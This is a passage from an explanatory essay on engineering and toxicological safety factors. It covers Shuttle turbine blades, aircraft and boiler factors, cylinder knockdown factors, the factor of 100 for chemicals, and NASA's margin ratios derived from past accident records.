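Feynman found that NASA had also weakened the safety factor for turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. Originally, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to approve. NASA later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines, then limited certain blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, which was how long one set had run when inspectors found cracks. American aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, so by their standard the factor of 2 in running time had disappeared. NASA could still say that no blade had failed, because it now counted only blades that broke completely.

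Stromeyer's rivet also had a much larger factor against breaking than against lesser damage. But Stromeyer distinguished the two kinds of failure to show how small the reserve was, whereas NASA changed its definition after cracks appeared. Feynman accepted that the blades might have been safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. That would have required good evidence about how cracks grew, and he did not think NASA had enough.

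### Comparing the cases

| Case | Quantity with a reserve | How the failure threatened or occurred | Did the reserve cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn Bridge | Pull the cables can withstand | Bad wire weakened the cables | Yes, with a factor of about five left |
| Tacoma Narrows | Strength under static forces | A flexible deck twisted in the wind | No |
| Comet | Strength under a few high pressures | Repeated pressure cracked the skin | No |
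| Challenger | Rubber left after erosion | Cold, stiff rings failed to seal the joint | No |

None of these is a clear case of a margin covering a completely unknown failure mode. The Brooklyn Bridge had enough spare strength, but engineers already worried about imperfect wire. The South Texas Project reactor is a better example. Unexpected buckling stopped its control rods short, which reduced the ability to keep the reactor shut down, but the plant had a reserve of that same ability.

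The Silver Bridge shows that a margin can fail even when an unforeseen mechanism acts on the quantity the margin covers. A growing crack reduces the load a steel bar can carry, so spare strength helps at first, but if nobody finds the crack and it keeps growing, it eventually uses up the reserve. At South Texas, by contrast, the loss was small and operators learned of it immediately. A margin therefore works best against a mechanism that does limited damage or that people can discover and stop in time.

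The common-quantity test is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Once investigators know that the Tacoma deck twisted itself apart, it is obvious that static strength was the wrong quantity to hold in reserve. Before an accident, engineers can't identify the quantity that an unknown mechanism will act through, but they can list the quantities that have a reserve and look for important ones that don't. A designer who did this for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would have found ample strength but much less stiffness than in any comparable bridge. That would have been a reason to be careful about relying on the reserve of strength, though it would not have predicted flutter.

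The test also depends on how broadly people describe a quantity, and it is useful only if engineers describe the reserve as they measured it. De Havilland had measured the Comet's reserve against a few high pressures and wrongly assumed that this guaranteed a reserve against thousands of lower ones. If "strength" includes strength under repeated loads, someone could describe the same failure as too little strength. Dr. Drang's other example of a missed failure mode, the brittle fracture of Liberty ships, likewise involved a type of strength that engineers did not understand.

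### Failures that nobody recorded

Four famous cases cannot show how often margins work, because collapses often lead to inquiries, while structures that survive usually attract no attention. Suppose an unsuspected process weakens 100 bridges, and their margins save 90 of them. Investigators find the process in all 10 collapsed bridges, and inspectors happen to find it in 2 of the survivors. The historical record then contains 12 cases, and the margin worked in only 2 of them, or 17 percent, even though margins saved 90 percent of the weakened bridges.

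The Brooklyn Bridge case nearly went unrecorded in this way. If the inspectors had not noticed the pile of rejected wire, the bridge would probably still have stood, and nobody would have counted it as a success for safety factors. Even after Roebling reported the fraud, the trustees chose not to publicize it. Many similar frauds, bad batches of steel and unexpected loads may have gone unnoticed because the structures had enough spare strength. These are also the surprises most likely to pass the common-quantity test, so margins have probably worked more often than the famous failures suggest.

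A structure's survival does not show that its margin saved it. Petroski, in a passage quoted in Novel Investor's *To Engineer is Human*, pointed out that one bridge may be lucky enough to have flawless steel, good maintenance and no overloading, while another of the same design has none of these advantages. The lucky bridge may never have needed its margin. Other structures that have survived so far may still fail. The Silver Bridge would have looked like a success in its thirty-ninth year, before it collapsed, and the London Review of Books suggests that failures waiting to happen far outnumber those that have occurred.

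Engineers could get better evidence by examining structures that have not failed. Sayenga proposes analysing the Brooklyn Bridge's cables when the bridge is retired, which could reveal how much strength the bad wire, couplings and corrosion have removed. A New York City study recommended a two-year inspection of the cables before any widening of the walkway. If engineers regularly took apart a random sample of old structures, they could estimate how often unsuspected damage had used up part of the reserve without causing a collapse. Laboratory tests to destruction, such as buckling tests on thin shells, also avoid relying on famous accidents, but each covers only the conditions the experimenters thought to reproduce.

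## Sizing a margin from precedent, tests and animal studies

Engineers have usually had to choose a safety factor without counting failures, because nobody knows how many structures their margins have saved. Designers of aircraft and boilers started from factors that had already worked. Rocket designers crushed sample cylinders and relied on the worst results. Toxicologists can't test harmful doses on people, so they find a dose that is harmless to animals and divide it by a round number to estimate what people can tolerate. Each method gives a usable figure from little data, but only if the next case resembles the earlier ones.

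### The factor of 1.5 for aircraft

Aircraft designers work out the limit load, the highest load they expect in service. They multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry without breaking.

In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen trace the 1.5 factor to the US Army's air service. In the early 1920s the service nominally used a factor of 2, though engineers did not define it consistently. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a general requirement in March 1934. American civil aviation rules still require it.

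The evidence for a safety factor of 1.5 was that existing aircraft whose designs implied roughly that factor were flying safely. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, acknowledge that nobody could then support the number statistically. The Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when it began using the aluminium alloy that some engineers believe the number came from. That widely used alloy breaks at about 1.5 times the stress that permanently deforms it, but the same ratio for a common aircraft steel was below 1.3.

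Like Petroski's lucky bridge, many of those aircraft may never have needed their margin. Flights that exceed the limit load are more informative. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board felt up to five times normal gravity. Airliners typically have a limit of 2.5 times gravity, so a factor of 1.5 would cover only 3.75. The aircraft survived, perhaps because it was light after burning most of its fuel, or because it was stronger than the rules required. In 1963 a Boeing 720 broke up in a thunderstorm over Florida. Zipay and colleagues list several cases of survival and several of breakup, but they picked dramatic examples, so the list can't show how often the factor is enough.

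They also use a simple model to show how much the factor protects against overloads. Suppose that loads follow a normal distribution around zero, the limit load is three standard deviations out, and every aircraft breaks at exactly its ultimate load. With a factor of 1.5, the aircraft breaks at 4.5 standard deviations, and about 3 loads in a million exceed that. With a factor of 1.4, about 13 in a million exceed the breaking point. They estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save only about 4 percent of the structure's weight.

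Engineers disagree about what else the 1.5 covers. Zipay and colleagues say it covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors, and they call it "merely a serendipitous occurrence" if the factor prevents a failure from a misdrilled hole. Yet *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, a technical bulletin, describes the same 1.5 as compensating for various problems in design, manufacture and upkeep. Hansson's list of five purposes is broader still. Zipay and colleagues have a good reason for their narrow list, though, because a designer who relies on the factor to excuse a doubtful calculation has less of it left for loads above the limit.

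The ultimate factor has stayed the same while engineering methods have improved. Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann (1987), in *Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters*, observed that engineers could by then predict loads more accurately, which seems to justify a smaller factor. But they also gave the opposing argument that designers use better predictions to remove spare material, so the structure has less strength beyond what the factor requires.

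People can also keep using a factor after dropping its original conditions. Engineers chose 1.4 for the booster of the X-20, a planned American spaceplane, and paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA later accepted 1.4 for spacecraft with a factor of only 1.0 against permanent deformation, although it added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads. Early in the shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a calculated factor of 2 could replace tests of modifications to certain Air Force payloads. Those payloads had already passed a full strength test, but other teams came to use the same factor for structures that had never been tested. Zipay and colleagues reject this practice because doubling the calculated strength does not help if the designer has misunderstood which parts carry the load.

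### Lowering the factor for boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has lowered the safety factor in its boiler code several times. The first edition, published in 1915, limited the stress in the steel to a fifth of its breaking strength, a factor of 5. ASME reduced this to 4 during the Second World War to save steel, and kept the lower factor afterwards because vessels built with it had performed well. In 1999 ASME lowered the factor to 3.5, citing better steel, welding and inspection, and good experience in countries with lower factors.

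ASME also set up a committee to find out how designers could use higher stresses without making vessels less safe. Much like Stromeyer, the committee reasoned that part of the old factor reflected ignorance of the stress at particular points, so designers who calculated those stresses could use a smaller factor. From the 1960s ASME allowed a factor of 3 for pressure vessels designed with this more detailed analysis, and in 2007 it lowered that to 2.4.

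These reductions were less risky than they look. A vessel with a factor F can lose a share 1 − 1/F of its strength before it bursts at its working pressure:

| Factor | Strength it can lose | Wall thickness compared with a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 3.5 | 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 48% |

ASME saved 30 percent of the steel in the wall by cutting the safety factor from 5 to 3.5. It gave up protection only against damage that removes between 71 and 80 percent of the strength, and probably few kinds of damage fall within such a narrow range. The same proportional cut from a factor of 2 would leave 1.4, and would give up protection against any loss between 29 and 50 percent. As with the hanger manufacturer who went from 3 to 1.9, earlier successful reductions are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

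### Crushing cylinders to find a lower bound

Designers of thin metal cylinders had a theory that overestimated how much load the cylinders could carry. A thin cylinder loaded from above can suddenly buckle, as an empty drink can does when someone stands on it. Aircraft makers began to use thin shells to carry loads in the late 1920s, and researchers found that cylinders buckled far below the calculated load. According to NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020), some failed at only 10 percent of it. The results varied widely, even when one researcher tested supposedly identical cylinders.

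Engineers could not explain the gap, so they measured it. They plotted the test results, drew a line underneath them, and used that line for design:

knockdown factor = lower bound of test loads / calculated buckling load

For plain cylinders the knockdown factor was typically a quarter or a third. Suppose that theory predicts buckling at 900 units and the knockdown factor is a third. The designer then assumes that the cylinder will buckle at 300 and divides that by an ordinary safety factor, say 1.4, to get a maximum permitted load of about 214. The theoretical buckling load is 4.2 times this limit, but most of that margin corrects for error in the theory. The actual safety factor is 1.4 for a cylinder as weak as the worst ones tested and 2.3 for one that buckles at 500.

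Researchers took decades to explain why cylinders buckled below the calculated load. The earlier theory had assumed a perfect cylinder, which nobody can make. Theodore von Karman and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that a compressed cylinder can settle into buckled shapes at loads well below the calculated one. A small dent or unevenness is enough to tip it into one of them. In 1950 Donnell and Wan added such imperfections to the calculation and found that the buckling load dropped markedly as the imperfections grew. Warner Koiter's mathematical theory confirmed how sensitive cylinders are to them.

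Engineers therefore had a margin that worked before they understood the cause of the failures. They knew that the cylinders buckled, but not why they did so at such low loads. Their tests captured the effect because the sample cylinders had the same sort of imperfections as real ones, unlike the well-bonded fuselage in Boeing's test.

A lower bound on strength taken from test results can still be higher than the strength of an untested cylinder, especially when few have been tested. If n cylinders of the same kind have been tested, the chance that the next one will be weaker than all of them is 1 / (n + 1). After 99 tests, that chance is 1 in 100. Reducing it to 7 in 100,000, the failure probability that European building codes aim for, would take about 14,000 tests. Designers do not need that many, because they add a safety factor and the load rarely reaches its maximum.

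NASA first published its knockdown factors for cylinders in 1965 and revised them in 1968. Engineers used them successfully for the shuttle's boosters and external tank, and later for the Space Launch System rocket. The 2020 revision warns that they can be far too cautious for modern cylinders, because the old specimens were made with outdated processes. The original guide also had no data on composite cylinders or on large ones machined from solid metal, so designers had to extrapolate. Composites can fail in additional ways, such as when their layers separate or their fibres come loose from the surrounding material, so the old tests on metal could not show whether the same factor was cautious enough for them.

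The revision keeps the old method but adds ways to calculate a factor for a particular design. Researchers began measuring the shapes of real cylinders in the late 1960s and found that each manufacturing process leaves a characteristic pattern of imperfections. A cylinder made from eight curved panels, for example, tends to have eight waves around its circumference. Engineers can put such measurements into a computer model and check it against a few large tests. NASA's *Buckling Test and Analysis of the 8-Foot-Diameter Sandwich Composite Cylinder Test Article* describes one such test, from December 2017. When engineers have carefully measured the imperfections, supports and loads, the predicted buckling load is generally within 5 percent of the measured one. Using these more accurate predictions allows lighter rockets but removes some hidden safety margin.

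### The factor of 100 for chemicals

In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a rule for chemicals in food. Researchers find the highest dose that has no observed harmful effect on animals in a long study, and regulators divide it by 100. If rats show no effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people is

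50 / 100 = 0.5 mg/kg a day

or 35 milligrams a day for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms.

The factor of 100 was a guess. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) recounts that it was originally meant to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food make one another more harmful. An international expert committee on food additives endorsed the factor in 1957 and described it as arbitrary.

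Between the 1970s and early 1980s, toxicologists came to explain the factor of 100 as 10 × 10. The first 10 assumes that people may be ten times as sensitive as the test animals, and the second that some people may be ten times as sensitive as the average person. Exposure to mixtures was no longer among the reasons for the factor, but it stayed at 100. This matters when chemicals act in the same way and their effects add up. If someone takes in ten of them, each at its acceptable dose, the combined dose is only 10 times below the no-effect level instead of 100.

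In the 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of 10 again, into a part for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and a part for how strongly the body reacts to it. For differences between species, the parts are 4 and 2.5. Renwick admitted that the limited data could justify a 10 for absorption and removal alone, but he chose parts that multiplied to the existing 10 so that regulators would not need "a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". The code writers did something similar when they matched new structural rules to accepted designs. The split still lets regulators replace one part when they have data for it. If people absorb and remove a chemical exactly as rats do, the 4 becomes 1 and the overall factor falls from 100 to 25.

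### Charging for studies nobody did

Toxicologists have one factor that deals openly with harms nobody has looked for. Clausen and Cantwell give a common formula for the reference dose, the daily amount that is unlikely to put people at appreciable risk:

reference dose = no-effect dose / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

U_A is for using animals, U_H for differences among humans, and U_S for studies shorter than a lifetime. M is for any further adjustment that experts think necessary. U_D is the database factor, which applies when studies are missing. Suppose that nobody has tested whether the chemical in the example harms unborn animals, and regulators choose a database factor of 3. The reference dose becomes

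50 / (10 × 10 × 3) ≈ 0.17 mg/kg a day

The charge gives the manufacturer a reason to do the study, since a reassuring result would bring the acceptable dose back to 0.5.

A database factor of 3 is large enough if the missing study would have found a no-effect dose for unborn animals of at least a third of the existing one, or about 17 milligrams. If that dose is 20 milligrams, the correct reference dose is 0.2, so the 0.17 produced by the factor is low enough. If it is 5 milligrams, the correct reference dose is 0.05, and 0.17 is more than three times the correct dose.

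Regulators have no standard value for the factor that covers missing studies. Clausen and Cantwell report a range from 1 to 100. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed its factors in October 2026. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) recommend no default for missing studies in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*. They would rather get the data, and otherwise have experts choose and justify a number for each chemical.

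For short studies, by contrast, toxicologists can compare many chemicals that have had both a short and a long test. Bennekou and colleagues cite an analysis of 289 pesticide evaluations. In rats, the no-effect dose in three-month studies was typically 2.5 times the one in long-term studies, and in a quarter of the comparisons it was more than 5.1 times as high. EFSA nevertheless uses a factor of only 2, partly because growing rats eat less food for their weight as they age. The same concentration in their feed therefore gives them a smaller average dose in a longer study, which alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Toxicologists could estimate a database factor in the same way, from chemicals that have had every study, if the chemicals with missing studies were similar to them. They may differ, because a company that suspects a problem has a motive to put off the study that would reveal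 it.

Calling all these numbers safety factors can exaggerate how much safety they provide. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* separates the US Environmental Protection Agency's five factors by what they do. The factors for animals, short studies and missing studies only convert the result into an estimate for the right species, duration or effect. On this view, when a dose is set 300 times below the rats' no-effect level, 10 × 3 = 30 of that margin converts the result, and only the remaining factor of 10 reduces the projected risk. A knockdown factor also mostly corrects a calculation.

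The database factor also depends on a list of studies that a chemical should have had. A chemical that has had them all gets a factor of 1, so regulators add no margin for harm that none of the standard studies would detect. Any protection people have against such harm comes from whatever part of the factor of 100 is left after accounting for the known differences.

### Less is not always safer

Dividing a dose by 100 makes sense only if a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one. Clausen and Cantwell call this the monotonicity assumption. It clearly fails for vitamins and other nutrients, since too little is also dangerous. Some researchers believe it also fails for certain chemicals that imitate hormones, though others dispute how often this happens at doses that matter. If a chemical harmed rats at 0.5 milligrams but not at 50, researchers who tested only 50 and above would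 miss the harm, and the rule would set the limit at 0.5 milligrams, the harmful dose. The assumption can fail in engineering too, as it did when a harsh strength test made de Havilland's cabin section last longer.

A dose with "no observed effect" can also have a real effect that the study missed. If fifty rats stay healthy, the zero-failure bound still allows for the dose harming 6 percent of such rats. If risk is proportional to dose, dividing the dose by 100 lowers that to 6 in 10,000, which is still above the 1 in 100,000 or less that toxicologists often treat as negligible. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, it falls to 6 in a million. Hansson's entry *Safety Factors* points out that the relation between dose and risk at very low doses is always unknown, so nobody can say exactly how much a factor of 100 reduces the risk.

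Small or insensitive studies are also less likely to detect harm, so they tend to produce higher no-effect doses, which rewards poor research. Many toxicologists therefore prefer a benchmark dose. They fit a curve to all the results, estimate the dose that causes a chosen small increase in harm, and use the lower end of the confidence range for that dose. A smaller study has a wider range, so it leads to a lower acceptable dose.

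### Whether the tenfold factors are large enough

Part of the factor of 10 for species is needed just for body size. Small animals use more energy per kilogram and usually get rid of chemicals faster. If energy use rises with body weight to the power of three quarters, a person of 70 kilograms is more sensitive per kilogram than a rat of 250 grams by a factor of

(70 / 0.25)^0.25 ≈ 4

That leaves 2.5 for every other difference between rats and people. For mice the size factor is 7, which leaves only 1.4.

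Martin and colleagues collected comparisons that suggest a factor of 10 is often too small. In one comparison of 61 cancer drugs, researchers divided the dose that killed a tenth of the animals by the highest dose patients could tolerate. The ratio was above 10 for 37 percent of the drugs in mice, 19 percent in rats and 3 percent in dogs. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the patients were very ill, the drugs were usually injected, and comparing a lethal dose with a tolerable one probably exaggerates the difference.

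Differences among people can exceed 10 too. The part of that factor that covers absorbing and removing chemicals is about 3.2. In data on 44 drugs, 70 percent of premature babies in their first week took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half of a dose. No children between two months and eighteen years old took that long. Genes can matter even more. Protecting 99 percent of people with a weak version of CYP2D6, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, could require a factor of 52. However, a weak enzyme does not always lead to a high level in the blood, because the body may remove some of these drugs in other ways.

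Multiplying two factors of 10 is less cautious than it seems if neither is a worst-case value. Martin and colleagues calculated, from the analysis they considered best, that a combined factor of 100 would be too small for 15 to 20 percent of chemicals when regulators start from rat data. Other analyses gave figures from under 5 percent to nearly 40 percent, depending mainly on the assumed distributions. These figures undermine the common belief that a factor of 100 leaves ample room for mixtures or unlisted effects. They don't mean that this many chemicals are harming people, because most people take in much less than the acceptable dose.

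In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, an EFSA working group looked for reasons to doubt the safety factor of 100 in the case it was assessing and found none. Supporters of the factor can cite this, but a lack of evidence against a number is weak support for it. A default factor can cover only some share of chemicals, and *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that uncertainty about how much chemicals vary requires a larger factor to cover the same share.

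Bennekou and colleagues kept the safety factor of 100 in 2026 but recommended that EFSA convene an international group of experts to examine its basis. EFSA will not change the factor on its own because regulators around the world use it.

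## Sizing a margin from the record of past surprises

Engineers can check how far risk calculations for earlier systems fell short and use the shortfall to size a margin for the next system, as Benjamin and colleagues did for NASA. If earlier spacecraft were about five times as dangerous as a careful assessment would have shown, NASA should require a calculated risk of at most a fifth of the maximum it will tolerate. Because this margin applies to the probability of failure rather than to strength, engineers don't have to guess which physical quantity an unknown mechanism will act through, but they also can't use the margin to decide what to strengthen.

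NASA's contractors routinely keep reserves of money, time and mass, but NASA traditionally required no reserve in the calculated probability of an accident. NASA's safety advisory panel objected in its 2014 report, warning that the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be much riskier than calculated, especially on early flights. Benjamin and colleagues point out that large space projects have cost several times their original estimates: about 3 times for Apollo, 3.3 for the Hubble Space Telescope and 3.6 for the James Webb Space Telescope. They suspect that the causes of these overruns, such as time pressure and technical complexity, also lead people to underestimate the risk of accidents. However, cost overruns are much easier to observe than errors in a small probability.

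### From a limit to a requirement

The margin ratio, R, is the risk from unknown and underappreciated sources divided by the calculated risk. It follows that

total risk = calculated risk × (1 + R)

highest acceptable calculated risk = limit on total risk / (1 + R)

Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 500 chance of losing the crew on a flight, and the margin ratio is 4. The calculated risk must then be no more than 1 in 2,500. A spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 has an estimated total risk of 1 in 200, which is too high even though the calculated risk alone is half the accepted limit.

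*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes how a programme would use the margin. The contractor shows that the calculated risk is low enough, and the organisation that set the requirement has to justify the size of the margin. The margin shrinks as flights reveal hidden problems. If the calculated risk is too high at the design stage, engineers can improve the design, or managers can reduce the margin by changing the organisation so that surprises become less likely.

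### How far calculations fell short

NASA analysts applied a detailed risk model built after the Columbia accident to the Space Shuttle as it had been at each launch. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed assessment would have shown if neither Shuttle accident had happened, by lowering the probabilities of debris strikes and booster failure. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the risk calculated with hindsight was about 5 times as high as the risk calculated without it. Before the 87th flight, it was about 3 times as high.

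The record for rockets is much longer. Benjamin and colleagues looked at the first five launches of each of 15 rocket families and counted 21 failures in 75 launches, or 28 percent. The long-run failure rate for a set of 19 families was about 7 percent. This fourfold difference partly reflects engineers reducing known risks as technology improves, so it is not the ratio they wanted.

Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for three rockets. They estimated that early risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family and 3 times for the American Atlas. For Delta the ratio was close to 1, because engineers had developed Delta from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. Most of these programmes had no probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues had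 to infer the known risk from how failure rates fell over time.

For the Shuttle and all three rockets, the early risk halved in about 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to the common policy of fixing each problem as soon as its cause became clear. At that rate, 125 flights would reduce the risk to about a ninth of its starting value.

Nuclear power gives a similar range. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern assessment of its kind, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, reactors worldwide had operated for a combined 15,080 years and had three accidents with core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years, or 4 times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 years, a rate 10 times the prediction.

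Benjamin and colleagues also used records of how military and industrial equipment became more reliable with use. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for some hydromechanical devices and up to 6 times for US Army systems such as helicopters and radar. They assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of 2, as it seemed to for the Shuttle's known risks, which left ratios of total to known risk of 6 and 3.

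### The margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues turned these results into guidelines. In the table, "new technology" includes new combinations of existing technology, tightly connected systems, and designs scaled up beyond engineers' experience. The last column applies each ratio to the limit of 1 in 500.

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main basis | Highest calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights | 1 in 500 |
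| About 1 | New system without new technology; mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 2 | New technology; moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,500 |
| About 2 | New technology; significant time pressure; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Shuttle, if NASA had made its post-Columbia improvements before the first flight | 1 in 1,500 |
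| About 4 | New technology; significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; somewhat hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 2,500 |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond experience; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management | Soyuz, first 75 flights | 1 in 5,000 |

A Shuttle-like project could reduce its ratio from 4 to 2 by putting safety first and encouraging staff to speak up, which would raise its permitted calculated risk from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,500. The reduction is reasonable if schedule pressure and poor communication cause surprises. Both official investigations of the Shuttle accidents cited schedule and budget pressure, and a standard method for estimating human error multiplies the error rate by 5 when people are always short of time. But the lower ratio is for a reformed Shuttle programme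 that never existed, and managers can easily claim that they put safety first.

Each ratio above zero also rests mainly on a single vehicle. Soyuz differed from Delta in technology, deadlines and management, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The guidelines' table also gives systems like Delta a margin ratio of 1, which is more cautious than the data imply. Delta's total risk was about equal to its known risk, which implies a ratio of 0.

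### Few accidents and much hindsight

The Shuttle's accident record alone cannot confirm a factor of 5. If the risk had been 1 in 60 per flight, a fifth of the hindsight figure of 1 in 12, NASA would still have had about a one in three chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 12 throughout, NASA would have had only about a 12 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. The factor therefore depends heavily on the later risk model. The model's builders knew which parts had failed, and people who know how an accident happened may exaggerate how likely it was.

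Another problem is that the factor compares the hindsight figure with an assessment nobody made at the time. Benjamin and colleagues also report actual estimates from the period. In 1982 the consulting firm J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, relying more on data, put it at about 1 in 35. If the true figure was 1 in 12, Wiggins was 80 to 800 times too low and Weatherwax only about 3 times too low. A margin ratio of 4 would have more than corrected Weatherwax's estimate. Applied to Wiggins's highest estimate, 1 in 1,000, it would have given a total risk of only 1 in 200.

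The nuclear ratio is also imprecise. With only three accidents, a 95 percent confidence range for the true rate runs from slightly below the study's prediction to almost 12 times that prediction. It also depends on what counts as an accident. Benjamin and colleagues counted Fukushima once because a single event started it, although they describe three melts there. Counting each melt would raise the total to five and the ratio from 4 to between 6 and 7.

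### Choosing the comparison systems

Anyone who uses this method must decide which earlier systems the new one resembles. Suppose a company puts a new capsule on a rocket that has flown 200 times, and the limit on risk is 1 in 500. If the capsule is mostly a refinement of older ones, Delta is the natural comparison, the ratio is about 1, and the calculated risk must be below 1 in 1,000. If the connections between capsule and rocket are new and the company is short of time, the Shuttle is a better match, the ratio is about 4, and the calculated risk must be below 1 in 2,500. The company has a reason to prefer the Delta comparison, since it allows a higher calculated risk. The accident record cannot settle which comparison is right, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

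The same problem affects the data behind the table. The Reactor Safety Study made its prediction for American reactors, but Chernobyl was a Soviet design and Fukushima is in Japan. Counting only American reactors would leave one accident.

The choice of rockets also matters. Benjamin and colleagues report 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide from 1957 to 1999, but the 19 rocket families they chose account for only 251 failures in 3,665 launches. If both counts define failure in the same way, the other 713 launches failed about 19 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the chosen families. This does not show that the margin ratios are too low, because the excluded rockets may also have had large known risks.

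Even a system's own record may stop being a good comparison. The Shuttle had flown about 90 times when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and in the hindsight model this raised the total risk of losing the crew by about 80 percent. A programme that qualifies for a margin of 0 after 125 flights could stop qualifying after one change of material.

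Benjamin and colleagues caution that most of their data come from the space programme, although the results seem to apply to some extent in other industries. They recommend other data or methods where these are more suitable, and they do not present the ratios as fixed rules.

### Mostly underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks, so the factor of 5 measures how badly people misjudged dangers they knew about. Benjamin and colleagues believe engineers had removed most of the unknowns before the first flight, because much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new features extensively.

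Two of the nuclear accidents come closer to involving unknown failure modes, but neither clearly does, because an analyst can omit a danger that other people already know about. The Reactor Safety Study left poor control-room instruments out of its calculation, and they later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a sort that risk analysts did not yet model.

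The margin still helps somewhat against unknown failure modes, since any reduction in calculated risk leaves more room for them. But its size would be right for them only by luck, or if the risk from unknown failure modes tends to be larger where underappreciated risks are larger.

### What the ratio multiplies

The ratios apply only when the assessment covers the known risks in full and agrees with results from similar systems that have long operating records. An error in the assessment produces a proportional error in the total. Suppose a limited study gives a risk of 1 in 2,500 because it leaves out half of the known risk. The known risk is really 1 in 1,250, and with a margin ratio of 4 the total is 1 in 250, twice the limit.

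Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio instead of adding a fixed amount because many safety improvements work against several dangers at once, so using them to reduce known risks should reduce unknown ones too. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris.

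A narrow improvement breaks this link. If the calculated risk is 10 in 10,000 and the ratio is 4, the estimated total is 50 in 10,000. Replacing one unreliable valve might halve the calculated risk, and the formula would then halve the estimated total to 25 in 10,000. But if the new valve doesn't reduce the other 40 in 10,000, the true total is still 45 in 10,000.

The ratio can also discourage people from looking for hazards. Suppose a project has a calculated risk of 4 in 10,000 and an estimated total of 20 in 10,000, exactly the limit. Its analysts then discover a hazard that contributes 2 in 10,000. The calculated risk rises to 6 and the estimated total to 30, so the project exceeds the limit, although the spacecraft is no more dangerous than before. To keep the estimate at 20, its managers would have to lower the ratio from 4 to about 2.3. Toxicologists' database factor encourages research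 instead, because a company can reduce it by doing a missing study. Dezfuli and colleagues expect engineers to reduce newly discovered risks until the calculation meets the requirement again. That makes the spacecraft safer, but the project still has a reason not to search hard.

### Widening error bars

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter also used past mistakes to correct current estimates, but he had many more of them to work with. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), he examined repeated measurements of the same physical quantities, national population projections, and projections for the US energy sector. In each case, he compared old estimates and their stated uncertainties with later, better values. Experts had been overconfident, and large errors were far more common than a normal distribution predicts.

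Shlyakhter therefore described large errors with an exponential distribution, which falls off more slowly. In its simplest form,

chance of an error larger than t standard deviations = e^(−t/s)

where the standard deviation is the one the experts stated and s comes from the record of past errors. If s is 1, about 5 percent of errors exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.3 percent under a normal distribution.

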